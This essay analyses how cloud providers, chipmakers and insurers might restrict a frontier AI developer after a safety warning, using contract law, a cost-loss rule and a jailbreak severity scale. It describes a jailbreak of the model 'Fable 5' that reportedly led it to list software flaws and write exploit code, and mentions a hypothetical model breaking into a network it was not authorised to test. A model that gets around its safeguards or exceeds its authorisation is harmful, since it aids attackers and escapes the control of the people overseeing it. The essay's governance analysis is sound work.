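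A chipmaker keeps some influence over a developer through support and software. Large clusters need replacement parts, engineers who can diagnose faults, and updates to the programs that make thousands of chips work together. If Nvidia withdrew these, the developer could keep using the software it had, but pressure would build over months as it faced more breakdowns and missed later improvements.

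Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and expects 10,000 more each month. If the chipmaker withholds deliveries for three months, the developer will have 100,000 chips instead of 130,000. That is 23% less computing power than it planned, but still enough to keep serving a dangerous model to every customer. Withholding chips might delay the next training run, so it is a better response to a finding about the developer's future models than to a jailbreak in a model already on sale.

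The developer often isn't the chipmaker's customer. Nvidia sells many of its chips to cloud providers and server manufacturers, and could cut off one of their customers only by persuading them to do so or by putting conditions in its sales contracts. Google and Amazon can more easily cut off a developer that uses the chips they design, because they mainly rent those chips out from their own data centres.

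A chipmaker can generally choose its customers, so refusing a new order is legally simple in most cases. Refusing to deliver chips it has already agreed to sell is a breach unless the contract provides an excuse. American sales law lets a seller suspend delivery if it has reasonable grounds to doubt that the buyer will meet its own obligations, chiefly payment. The danger of a developer's model is therefore not enough to justify suspension if the developer can still pay. If the chipmaker withholds promised chips, the developer may buy elsewhere and claim the extra cost, which could be very large when chips are scarce.

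### Insurers can act on weaker evidence, but have less at stake

An outsider's warning can affect a developer's insurance before the policy begins. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, a business applying for cover must make a "fair presentation" of the risk. It must disclose anything it knows, or ought to know, that would influence a prudent insurer's decision on whether to offer cover and on what terms. A developer would very likely have to disclose a serious finding from a government evaluator.

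A developer may have to disclose the finding even if it is false. In *Brotherton v. Aseguradora Colseguros* (2003), a dispute over undisclosed press allegations about a Colombian company's former president, the English Court of Appeal held that allegations can be material when the parties make the contract, even if they later prove unfounded. A developer that thinks a warning is baseless would therefore be wise to disclose it and explain why it thinks so. American rules vary by state and generally depend more on whether the applicant answered the insurer's questions truthfully.

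A developer that keeps quiet may find its cover worth less than it thought. If it acted deliberately or recklessly, a British insurer may cancel the policy from the start and keep the premium. If it was merely careless and the insurer would have charged more, the insurer may reduce each claim in proportion:

payment = claim × (premium charged ÷ premium it would have charged)

If the insurer charged £1 million but would have charged £2.5 million had it known of the finding, it pays 40% of the claim, or £20 million on a £50 million claim. This remedy is more finely graded than a cloud provider's choice between service and no service.

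Insurers find it harder to respond to a finding that arrives halfway through a policy. Under New York law, for example, an insurer can cancel an ordinary commercial policy that has run for 60 days only for certain listed reasons. One is an act or omission during the policy period that substantially and materially increases the hazard. A developer's decision to switch off its safeguards might meet that test, but the discovery of a weakness that had been there all along might show only that the insurer misjudged the risk. Many states exempt insurers in the specialist market for unusual risks from such rules, so the policy's wording may matter more for AI cover.

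An insurer can write conditions into the policy, for example that the developer must report serious findings within a week, commission an independent test or keep a particular safeguard switched on. Under English law, if the developer breaks a condition but can show that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred, the insurer generally still has to pay.

An insurer needs no proof to change its terms or refuse cover at renewal, because it is deciding whether to enter a new contract. Some jurisdictions require it to give notice of these changes. Suspicion is an ordinary reason to charge more. But policies commonly run for a year, and a model could spread widely before renewal.

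An insurer's threat to withdraw cover is weak mainly because AI developers have little cover to lose. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would have covered only a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in September 2025 to settle a single copyright case brought by authors. Some insurers have since moved to exclude AI losses from general business policies, which leaves developers bearing even more of the risk.

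A developer that already carries most of its own risk will not change its behaviour very much if it loses its insurance. An insurer has more influence if the developer's customers insist on cover, or if the policy it threatens to withdraw protects directors from personal claims. For a large frontier developer, the insurer's questions may well matter more than its money, because the developer can later lose its cover if it answers falsely.

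### Liability for acting, and for doing nothing

A cloud provider that wrongly suspends a developer has usually broken its contract, but its terms limit the damages it owes. AWS excludes liability for lost profits, lost customers and the unavailability of its services, and caps its total liability at what the customer paid for the relevant services in the previous 12 months. Google's older terms and Microsoft's agreement have similar caps and also exclude lost profits.

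For a frontier developer, the exclusions matter more than the liability cap. A developer that pays a provider $2 billion a year and loses $100 million in profits during a mistaken suspension would be nowhere near the cap, but it could not recover the loss because the terms exclude lost profits. It might recover some of the loss if the provider acted in bad faith or with gross negligence, since many American courts refuse to enforce such exclusions then. The developer may also have negotiated a less one-sided contract.

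The developer's other likely claim is tortious interference, which means deliberately and improperly disrupting someone's contracts or business relationships. A developer might bring it against a provider that cut off its customers or urged another supplier to drop it. *Parler* suggests that the claim will usually fail if the provider had a contractual right to act and no improper purpose. American courts also commonly treat giving truthful information as a defence, so a provider that passes on a researcher's logs is safer than one that adds its own claim of a national emergency. An agreement between suppliers to refuse service raises separate antitrust questions.

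A cloud provider that cuts off an AI developer probably fears losing business more than paying damages. It loses the developer's fees, and perhaps the value of its investment in the developer, and it frightens its other customers. InfoQ quotes a Railway customer who moved to Microsoft's cloud in an emergency after the outage. A provider with a reputation for suspending accounts on weak evidence would lose business from companies that have nothing to do with AI.

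Doing nothing is legally safer. American law doesn't generally require a company to protect one party from another unless it has a special relationship with either. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that Twitter, Google and Facebook had assisted the group by failing to remove its accounts. The court unanimously rejected the claim and saw no duty requiring such companies to cut off customers they knew were misusing their services. The case concerned aiding terrorism, so it doesn't settle every negligence claim, but a cloud provider would cite it.

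A detailed warning may weaken a provider's legal defence if it keeps supplying the developer. Courts sometimes hold a company liable for supplying a dangerous thing to someone it knows is likely to misuse it, and a provider that had a reproduced finding could not easily plead ignorance. It is doubtful that rented computing power counts as a dangerous thing, so the risk is more plausible for a company that sells the model itself. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and can in some circumstances make distributors liable for defects.

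Even then, the provider may pass the cost on to the developer. AWS requires customers to cover its losses from third-party claims over their use of its services, and the liability cap doesn't limit those payments. But this protects Amazon only while the customer can pay. A catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the developer would leave the provider with the losses the developer couldn't cover.

Neither kind of liability, then, gives a cloud provider much reason to get the decision right. A mistaken suspension costs it little in damages and a failure to act may cost it nothing, so it is likely to worry more about losing a valuable customer, which favours inaction.

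### The protection for banks that report suspicions

Banks deal with a similar problem by reporting to the government. Under US rules, a bank must file a suspicious activity report on certain transactions, generally of $5,000 or more, if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve crime or serve no apparent lawful purpose. It normally has 30 days to file and doesn't have to prove anything.

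In return, the bank gets a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a company from liability for steps taken in good faith or, as here, for a specified kind of step. The customer cannot sue the bank for making the report, even if the suspicion was wrong or a contract promised confidentiality. Courts disagree about whether the bank must act in good faith. The federal appeals court in Atlanta has required a good-faith suspicion that someone broke the law, while those in New York and Boston have read the statute as having no such requirement.

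AWS currently promises not to disclose customers' content to a government unless the law or a binding order requires it. Amazon can report what its researchers learn by testing a public model, as it apparently did with Fable 5, but it could breach its own terms by volunteering a customer's logs. Congress could remove that obstacle by copying part of the banking statute for AI suppliers.

The bank's protection covers only the report. If the bank also closes the account, it must rely on its contract with the customer, as a cloud provider would. Suspicion is a sensible reason for a confidential report, because a mistaken report takes some of an investigator's time and often does the customer no harm, but it would be a poor reason for a shutdown. A safe harbour that protected suspensions on the same terms would let a provider suspend an AI developer as Google suspended Railway, with even less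 legal risk.

The secrecy rule for bank reports would need changing too. A bank is not allowed to tell a customer that it has filed a report, since a money launderer might move the money. But an AI developer is usually best able to fix a jailbreak, so it should hear about it quickly. Secrecy makes more sense when a whistleblower accuses the developer's managers of hiding evidence.

The banking system also collects far more reports than anyone can investigate closely, about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Banks have a strong incentive to report doubtful cases, because they risk penalties for failing to file a report and little for filing an unnecessary one. An AI scheme would probably produce far fewer reports, because there are so few frontier developers. But each report would concern a well-known company, and a leak could seriously damage it, so Congress would have good reason to insist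 that suppliers report in good faith.

### Know-your-customer rules for computing power

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed adapting banks' know-your-customer rules for cloud providers. These rules require a bank to establish who its customers are before it serves them and to watch for signs of trouble afterwards. Cloud providers would do this for customers who bought enough computing power to train a frontier model. They would verify identities, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Officials would adjust the threshold as technology changed, so that the scheme covered frontier developers without burdening ordinary businesses.

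The Commerce Department proposed a rule based on part of this idea in January 2024, after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told it to draft reporting rules for cloud providers. Providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The rule was narrower than Egan and Heim's proposal because it did not cover American developers. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The identity checks also rested on a 2021 order, so they kept part of their legal basis.

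California's vetoed SB 1047 also included customer checks. The Commerce Department's interim rule of November 2026 again addresses foreign customers, but only Chinese developers.

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider that received a warning would already have had records of the developer's large training runs and a government office to call. But Amazon knew who Anthropic was, and its executives could reach the Treasury Secretary within a day. They could not have learned from identity checks how much Fable 5's jailbreak helped an attacker.

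## How sure a supplier should be before it acts

Cloud contracts let a provider act on a reasonable belief that something is wrong, but they don't specify how likely the danger must be. Weather forecasters have long studied a simpler version of this problem, in which an organiser must decide how likely bad weather has to be before cancelling an outdoor event. The answer depends on what cancelling costs and how much it saves. A supplier can use almost the same calculation to decide whether to restrict an AI developer.

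### The cost-loss rule

The meteorologist Allan Murphy analysed the organiser's choice in 1969 using the cost-loss model. As Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020) explain in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, an organiser who cancels pays a cost C whatever the weather, while one who goes ahead loses L only if the weather is bad. If the probability of bad weather is p, going ahead costs pL on average, so the organiser should cancel when p is greater than C/L. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, which is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss exceeds 10%.

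The rule needs one change for AI, because a restriction rarely removes the whole danger. An attacker may already have what he wanted from the model, or may switch to another one. Let K be the cost of the restriction, which someone pays whether or not the danger is real. K includes the developer's lost business and its customers' interrupted work as well as the supplier's own costs. Let L be the average loss to expect if the danger is real and nobody acts, and e the fraction of that loss that the restriction averts. The expected costs are then:

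without the restriction: pL

with the restriction: K + p(1 − e)L

The restriction is worthwhile if the second figure is lower, which is true when:

p > K ÷ (eL)

Suppose L is $10 billion and a restriction would avert half of it, or $5 billion. (The figures here and in the examples below are invented.) If suspending a model costs $200 million, the supplier should do it when the probability of a real danger exceeds 4%. If blocking one jailbreak technique costs $1 million, the threshold is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Ending the contract at a cost of $5 billion is never justified, because it would cost as much as it saved even if the danger were certain.

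When the threshold is as low as 4%, a supplier can be right to act on alarms even if most of them turn out to be false. If a provider received ten warnings, each with a 10% chance of being right, suspending a model in response to all ten would cost $2 billion. On average, nine of the suspensions would be unnecessary and one would avert $5 billion in losses. Many false alarms therefore don't necessarily mean that a provider decided badly, though if they make people ignore later warnings, K should include that harm too.

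A supplier should compare restrictions with each other as well as with doing nothing. In the example, the block and the suspension both avert half the loss, so the supplier should always choose the block, which is $199 million cheaper. A suspension makes sense only if it averts more. If the block averted 30% of the loss and the suspension 50%, the extra $199 million would avert another $2 billion, and the supplier would need to be about 10% sure before choosing the suspension over the block.

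The fraction of harm averted, e, can matter more than the probability of harm. Because customers could get Fable 5 elsewhere, a suspension on Bedrock alone might have averted hardly any of the harm. If e were 1%, a $200 million suspension would not be worthwhile even if the harm were certain, and a $1 million block would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 1%.

L is just as important, and it was what people disagreed about in the Fable case. L is an average, so it has to include the chance that nobody exploits a real weakness. If a working jailbreak leads to a $10 billion loss only 8% of the time, L is $800 million, and the threshold for the $200 million suspension rises from 4% to 50%.

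In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) found that AI developers setting safety limits mostly asked whether a model's abilities could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely that harm was. They warn that this can make the limits too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences.

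### How evidence changes the probability

Suppose 1% of the warnings a provider receives concern a real danger, and the provider has a test that flags 90% of the real warnings and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 warnings, 100 are real and the test flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 are harmless and the test flags 495. So the chance that a flagged warning is real is 90 in 585, or about 15%. The test is fairly accurate, but most of the warnings it flags are harmless because harmless warnings are so common.

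Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly. It multiplies the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Here the ratio is 90% divided by 5%, or 18, so odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99. A second positive result from an independent test multiplies the odds by 18 again, giving 324 to 99, or a probability of 77%.

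The second result adds much less evidence if both tests have the same flaw. Two laboratories might, for example, use the same grading program, which counts attack code as successful whenever it runs without an error message, even if it does no damage. The second laboratory would then wrongly flag most of the harmless cases that the first did. If the second test flagged 80% of those cases, and still flagged 90% of the real dangers, a second positive would raise the probability only from 15% to 17%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* illustrates the problem with two security cameras pointed at the same spot. If a man who resembles the defendant walks past, both will record him, and a jury that treats the recordings as independent will overestimate the strength of the evidence.

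In *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (2013), the law professor Louis Kaplow shows how to turn a probability threshold into a requirement for evidence. He writes that many legal decision rules amount to asking whether the likelihood ratio exceeds some minimum. If 1% of warnings are real and the threshold for a suspension is 4%, the evidence must be at least about four times as probable if the danger is real as if it isn't, and one positive test is enough. If the threshold is 50%, the ratio must be at least 99, and the supplier needs two independent positives.

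All these results depend on the share of warnings assumed to be real at the start. If only one in 1,000 is real, the first positive test raises the probability to just 1.8%, which is too low for a suspension. If one in ten is real, the same test raises it to 67%. Lawyers disagree about whether courts should use such base rates. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) argues that a decision about someone's future conduct cannot sensibly ignore them, just as a doctor cannot interpret a test without knowing how common the disease is. Restricting an AI developer is a decision of that kind, but there have been too few warnings about frontier models to give a reliable base rate. A supplier would therefore have to start from a rough estimate and see how much its decision changed with other plausible figures.

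### The supplier's interest and society's

The 4% threshold is based on everyone's costs and losses. A supplier that considers only its own may reach a very different answer. Suppose it would bear $150 million of the $200 million cost of a suspension, mostly in lost fees and a fall in the value of its investment in the developer, but only 1% of the $5 billion loss if the danger were real. Suspending the model would cost it $150 million and save it at most $50 million, so it would not suspend the model even if it were certain that the danger was real.

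The supplier's threshold is society's threshold multiplied by the supplier's share of the cost and divided by its share of the loss. In this example, that is 4% × 75% ÷ 1%, or 300%.

A supplier can also be too quick to act. If its contract made the developer bear all but $1 million of the cost of a suspension, the supplier's threshold would be 2%, half of society's. If it competed with the developer and expected to win some of its customers, it might profit from a suspension even without any evidence of danger.

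This calculation may help explain why Amazon took its concerns to the government instead of withdrawing Fable 5 itself. If a report cost the supplier $100,000 in staff time and was as likely as a suspension to avert the loss, the supplier would gain from reporting whenever the probability exceeded 0.2%. The developer and its customers would bear most of the cost of any government order that followed. Suppliers' low thresholds for reporting are useful if officials check the reports, but they make it dangerous to treat a report as proof.

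Since private and social thresholds differ so much, Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable. They were writing about AI developers, whose decisions can harm people outside the company, but the argument applies to suppliers too. If regulators haven't set a threshold, a supplier can still estimate the costs to everyone and use society's threshold. That will be hard to explain to shareholders when the suspension costs $150 million and mostly benefits people outside the company. Changes to liability, including a safe harbour for careful suspensions, could bring the private threshold closer to society's.

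### Legal standards and a ladder of restrictions

Companies might prefer the courts' standards of proof, because "more likely than not" is easier to write into a contract than a probability of 4%. Kaplow notes in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* that burdens of proof already arise in private decisions such as dismissing an employee or launching a product.

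Three legal standards are useful here. American police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly. This requires specific facts that point to a crime, but the probability can be well below 50%, and courts haven't set a number. Most civil cases require a preponderance of the evidence, which means a probability above 50%. Some weightier civil decisions, such as committing a person to hospital against their will, require clear and convincing evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts at roughly 75% to 80%. A criminal conviction requires still more, perhaps 95%.

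On one account, each standard reflects how bad the two possible mistakes are. If wrongly holding someone liable is as bad as wrongly clearing him, the threshold should be 50%. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, it should be 90%. The cost-loss rule follows the same logic. A false alarm costs K, and a miss costs eL − K, because a supplier that does nothing avoids the cost of the restriction. For the $200 million suspension, a miss costs $4.8 billion, or 24 times as much as a false alarm. Odds of 1 to 24, or a 4% probability, are therefore enough to act.

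A preponderance standard gives the right answer only when a restriction does half as much harm as it would prevent. Kaplow makes a similar criticism of using fixed probabilities to regulate future conduct. An examiner should be surer that a driver is safe before letting him carry hazardous cargo than before giving him an ordinary licence. Patients can reasonably take vitamins that have a small chance of helping, but they should be nearly certain of benefiting before they accept a dangerous cancer treatment. Courts deciding whether to grant an injunction likewise weigh the harm to each side as well as the strength of the case.

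The table therefore treats the legal standards as defaults that a supplier can relax when the danger is catastrophic. It assumes that each restriction from the second row down would prevent half the loss, and its last column is a proposal.

| Restriction | Cost | Threshold if L is $800 million | Threshold if L is $10 billion | Default standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the developer to explain | Very small | Very low | Very low | A specific claim that someone can check |
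| Block one technique | $1 million | 0.25% | 0.02% | Reasonable suspicion |
| Suspend one model for a week | $200 million | 50% | 4% | Preponderance |
| Suspend the whole account for a week | $300 million | 75% | 6% | Clear and convincing evidence |
| End the contract | $5 billion | Never | Never | Clear and convincing evidence, and no cheaper step that would work |

For the larger danger, reasonable suspicion would be enough for either suspension, but it would have to rest on specific facts. A 4% probability would meet that standard if it were based on a successful test, but not if an executive had guessed it after reading a newspaper.

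Termination fails in both cases because it costs so much. It could pass if it averted more of the loss than other restrictions did. For example, a termination that cost $5 billion and averted a $6.5 billion loss would have a threshold of 77%, close to the usual figure for clear and convincing evidence.

Safety regulators use similar graded standards. According to Koessler and colleagues, the British nuclear regulator considers the risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, operators must under British safety law keep reducing the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they were worth. This middle standard gives regulators an option between letting a plant run as it is and closing it, though critics call it vague. Blocks and short suspensions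 likewise give suppliers options short of cutting off an AI developer entirely.

### When to wait for a second test

An event organiser who can check a better forecast tomorrow may do well to wait. Jewson and colleagues extended the cost-loss model to an event on Saturday, with one forecast on Thursday and a more accurate one on Friday. They found that cancelling on Thursday makes sense only if it is cheaper than cancelling on Friday. Otherwise the organiser loses nothing by waiting, because bad weather cannot do damage before the event.

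An AI supplier does not have that assurance, because someone may use a jailbreak while the supplier waits. Suppose again that L is $10 billion, that a suspension costs $200 million and averts half the loss, and that one test has raised the probability to 15%. The supplier could suspend the model now or wait for a second, independent test.

The second test would come back negative about 82% of the time. A negative result would lower the probability to 1.9%, and the supplier would not need to suspend the model. By waiting for it, the supplier would avoid an average of $164 million in suspension costs. But the second test would miss some real dangers, at an average cost of $77 million. Waiting is therefore better by $87 million on average, before counting any harm during the delay.

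To count that harm, suppose the supplier waits and suspends the model only if the second test is positive. If no harm occurred in the meantime, the suspension would avert $692 million in harm on average. Waiting is still the better choice if less than about 13% of that $692 million in harm occurs during the delay. If the harm would be spread evenly over 30 days, the supplier can wait just under four days. If attackers are already using the jailbreak, it may not be able to wait at all. If the finding is about a model still in training, the supplier may have weeks for a second test, unless the danger arises during training.

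A second test is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. Even a negative second result would leave the probability at 1.9%, far above the 0.02% threshold for the $1 million block, so the supplier should impose the block immediately and run the test with the block in place. The block also makes it safer to wait before suspending the model, because it prevents some of the harm.

### Objections to the rule

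Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, because there are few past incidents to learn from and nobody understands well how these systems fail. The relevant information is also split between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about who might want to attack and what they could damage. The paper concludes that limits on estimated risk should inform decisions about AI models but not settle them. It recommends that companies use such limits to choose capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger extra precautions, and then rely mainly on those thresholds, because testers can measure an ability more reliably than a risk.

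A supplier could use the cost-loss rule to choose observable triggers before any warning arrives. For example, it might decide to suspend a model if two laboratories using different methods reproduced a serious finding. Its staff would then only have to check whether that had happened, and would find it harder to move the threshold to suit a valued customer.

Rough probabilities are also enough for some decisions. If a supplier can only estimate that p is between 1% and 20%, and L is again $10 billion, it should still impose the $1 million block and should not end the contract. Only the suspension depends on where p lies in that range. A supplier that refuses to estimate p still has to decide whether to suspend the model, and will be relying on an unstated guess.

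The losses are also hard to estimate, partly because estimating them requires a judgement about what a life is worth. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the annual probability that regulators will accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. These regulators have far better data than anyone has on AI, so much of the variation probably comes from differences in values, which better tests of AI models would not remove.

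Critics may also object that a large enough L can justify anything. If someone claims that a model could cause $10 trillion of damage, the threshold for a termination that costs $5 billion falls to 0.1%. It is hard to be 99.9% sure that an alarming claim is false, so anyone could justify a termination by describing a bad enough disaster.

The probability p must be that of the specific danger claimed. A test showing that a model can write code to attack one hospital is very weak evidence that it could shut down every power grid. Larger claims usually deserve lower probabilities. A large L is a reason to choose termination over a less drastic step only if termination averts more of the loss. A restriction can also do harm, for example by taking a tool away from people who repair software flaws. That reduces e and could make the restriction worse than useless, however large L is.

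These replies don't remove the problem completely. If good evidence pointed to a 1% chance of a $10 trillion loss, and nothing cheaper would help, the supplier should follow the cost-loss rule and choose the $5 billion termination. Some regulators are more cautious about large disasters than the rule requires. When the number of deaths is ten times higher, the Dutch nuclear industry's limit makes the acceptable probability of an accident 100 times lower, whereas the cost-loss rule makes the threshold only ten times lower for a tenfold increase in the loss.

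Perhaps the most practical objection is that developers will hide evidence if suppliers punish them for it. A developer that tests its models thoroughly will find more weaknesses than one that barely looks, and it may stop sharing them if each one could lead to a suspension. Koessler and colleagues similarly worry that strict risk limits would encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates. They suggest splitting an estimate into steps and giving each step to a different assessor. One might estimate whether a jailbreak works reliably and another whether criminals would use it before the developer fixed it, so neither could easily control the result.

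The supplier should count any loss of openness by developers as part of the cost of a restriction. If it expects a suspension to discourage disclosures that would have prevented $300 million of harm, K rises from $200 million to $500 million, and the threshold rises from 4% to 10%. The adjustment should be smaller when an outsider made the finding, because the discovery did not depend on the developer's candour, though understanding it may still require the developer's help.

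A developer's refusal to cooperate can be evidence of danger. If a developer is three times as likely to withhold its test records when a danger is real as when it isn't, a refusal would raise the probability of danger from 15% to 35%. The supplier should first consider innocent reasons for the refusal, such as customers' privacy or trade secrets, which would make it weaker evidence.

Kaplow's analysis supports treating concealment more harshly than disclosure. Taking away a drunk driver's licence keeps him off the road and discourages others from driving drunk, so the right threshold has to reflect both effects. Similarly, suspending a developer that concealed a dangerous weakness may reduce the immediate danger and discourage other developers from hiding theirs. Suspending one that reported the weakness promptly would discourage the reporting that suppliers need. A supplier could therefore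 promise that a developer that discloses a weakness and starts to fix it will normally face a narrow block before any suspension, unless the danger is too urgent for the block to contain.

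## What a finding has to show

The cost-loss rule requires the probability of a specific danger, so a supplier must first identify which danger a finding concerns. The finding may be that the model has a dangerous capability, that its safeguards can fail, that it may act without authorisation, that the developer's security is weak, or that the developer has broken its own commitments. These claims need different evidence, and a restriction that helps with one can be useless against another.

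### Five claims and the restrictions they support

A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model can do when nothing stops it, such as breaking into a hospital's network with little human help. A tester can demonstrate it on an imperfect copy of the network. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that safe tests cannot fully reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and recommends that evaluators disclose such limits. Even a convincing demonstration mainly gives the supplier reason to ask who can use the model and what prevents misuse. A supplier would have grounds to stop selling a model like Mythos if the developer offered it to the public without working safeguards.

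A jailbreak proves that a safeguard failed, but on its own it is weak evidence of danger because nearly every model's safeguards fail eventually. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes jailbreaks as fundamental to machine learning and notes that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. If testers can jailbreak safe products about as often as dangerous ones, a jailbreak barely changes the odds that a model is dangerous (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). The person reporting it must also show that the safeguard was blocking something harmful. The finding could then justify blocking the technique or suspending the public model, but not stopping a training run or taking the model from vetted customers who already use it with fewer safeguards.

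A model acts without authorisation if, for example, an engineer asks it to test one company's network and it breaks into another's. Safeguards against malicious users don't prevent this, and it can happen inside the developer long before release. Such a finding is the best reason to halt a particular training run or cut its connection to the internet. It would justify withdrawing the developer's other models only if they behaved the same way. The evidence has to include the model's instructions as well as its logs, because the break-in might have been authorised. Tests for this danger are less mature. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards among the areas for which the company was still developing tests.

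If a developer's security is weak, a thief could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run the model without safeguards. Taking the model off sale would not help, because the weights would still be on badly protected machines. A cloud provider could demand an audit and refuse extra computing power for a more capable model until the developer had fixed the problem. An insurer could make the repairs a condition of cover.

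An engineer who proves that her managers skipped a promised safety test has shown that the developer is less trustworthy, but not that the model is dangerous. A supplier could demand the records and insist that someone run the test, but it would have little reason to suspend the model unless the test went badly, the developer refused to allow it, or the contract made the test a condition of service. In California a broken promise may also break the law, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But developers can rewrite their frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that all twelve companies' frameworks provided for updates.

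### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, after Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale it was developing with its Glasswing partners to rate jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. CJS resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes, and the table gives the two ends of each.

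| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | No gain | Expert-level output, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many distinct offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
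| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain is scored from 0 to 4. It concerns skill in hacking, whereas ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using AI models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because if a model lists fifty supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the real ones.

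The assessors add up the four scores and convert the total into a level:

- CJS-0, informational
- CJS-1, low
- CJS-2, medium
- CJS-3, high
- CJS-4, critical

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores makes sense if each point multiplies the seriousness. If one point triples it, for example, a jailbreak that scores one point higher on both breadth and discoverability is nine times as serious. But Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit", and a point on one axis may not be worth the same as a point on another.

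If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. This fits the cost-loss rule, because e is close to zero when an attacker can do the same thing with another tool.

Otherwise, the calculated level is a minimum, which assessors may raise if they think it understates the danger. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it. The model might have found an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, the developer might have no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or an attacker might be able to combine the jailbreak with another open weakness.

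*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's worked examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a standard attack on databases, is rated CJS-0 because common tutorials already explain it.

Anthropic uses the Log4Shell vulnerability to show how a rating can fall over time. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a very widely used piece of logging software, became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's example, if someone had jailbroken a model at that time to find the flaw, and no other tool could have found it, the capability gain would have been substantial. If someone did the same today, the gain would be zero and the rating would drop to CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw. This doesn't break the rule against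 lowering a level, since that rule limits the assessors' discretion within one assessment, and a later assessment starts from the tools available at the time.

The example also shows why assessors need discretion. A technique that found only Log4Shell would have scored zero for breadth even in 2021, so its total score might have seemed low for one of the worst software flaws in years. The assessors could then have raised the level.

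A supplier that relies on such a score should record the score's date and the tools used for comparison. It should repeat the comparison before extending a restriction, because a suspension that made sense when only one model could find a flaw is pointless once free scanners can find it.

### Amazon's finding on the scale

On the public evidence, Amazon's finding about Fable 5 was CJS-0. When Anthropic tested weaker models, they matched everything in the report, so the finding would score zero on capability gain and the scoring would stop there. If that zero is wrong, the other axes matter too.

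| Axis | Likely score | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero for the results Amazon demonstrated | Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and harder tasks might have revealed a gain |
| Breadth | Above zero, because the technique exposed several vulnerabilities | Whether it also worked for other tasks, such as writing malware |
| Ease of weaponisation | Unclear | The prompt may have been simple, but most of the output was a list of flaws and not an attack |
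| Discoverability | Anywhere from zero to the maximum | Amazon reported it privately, but others might easily have found it |

Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* relays a report that the jailbreak prompt was "fix this code". If so, the jailbreak took almost no skill, and ordinary programmers may have used it without noticing. It would then have rated near the top of the scale for discoverability even before the press described it.

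If the capability gain were scored 1 instead of 0, the other scores would count, and a simple, well-known technique could rate well above CJS-0. The rating therefore depends heavily on whether the gain was small or nonexistent, and Amazon's tests were poorly suited to deciding that. Moussouris says some of the flaws were already public, and a model may recognise those from its training data. A better test would use unpublished flaws of varying difficulty, including some too hard for the weaker models.

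Anthropic's account has a weak point too. The company says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. Its own list of cyber activities does treat finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. But it puts exploit development in a high-risk category that Fable 5 is supposed to block, and Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Unless a bare demonstration falls outside that category, the safeguard failed, even if the technique added no capability.

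### The choice of baseline

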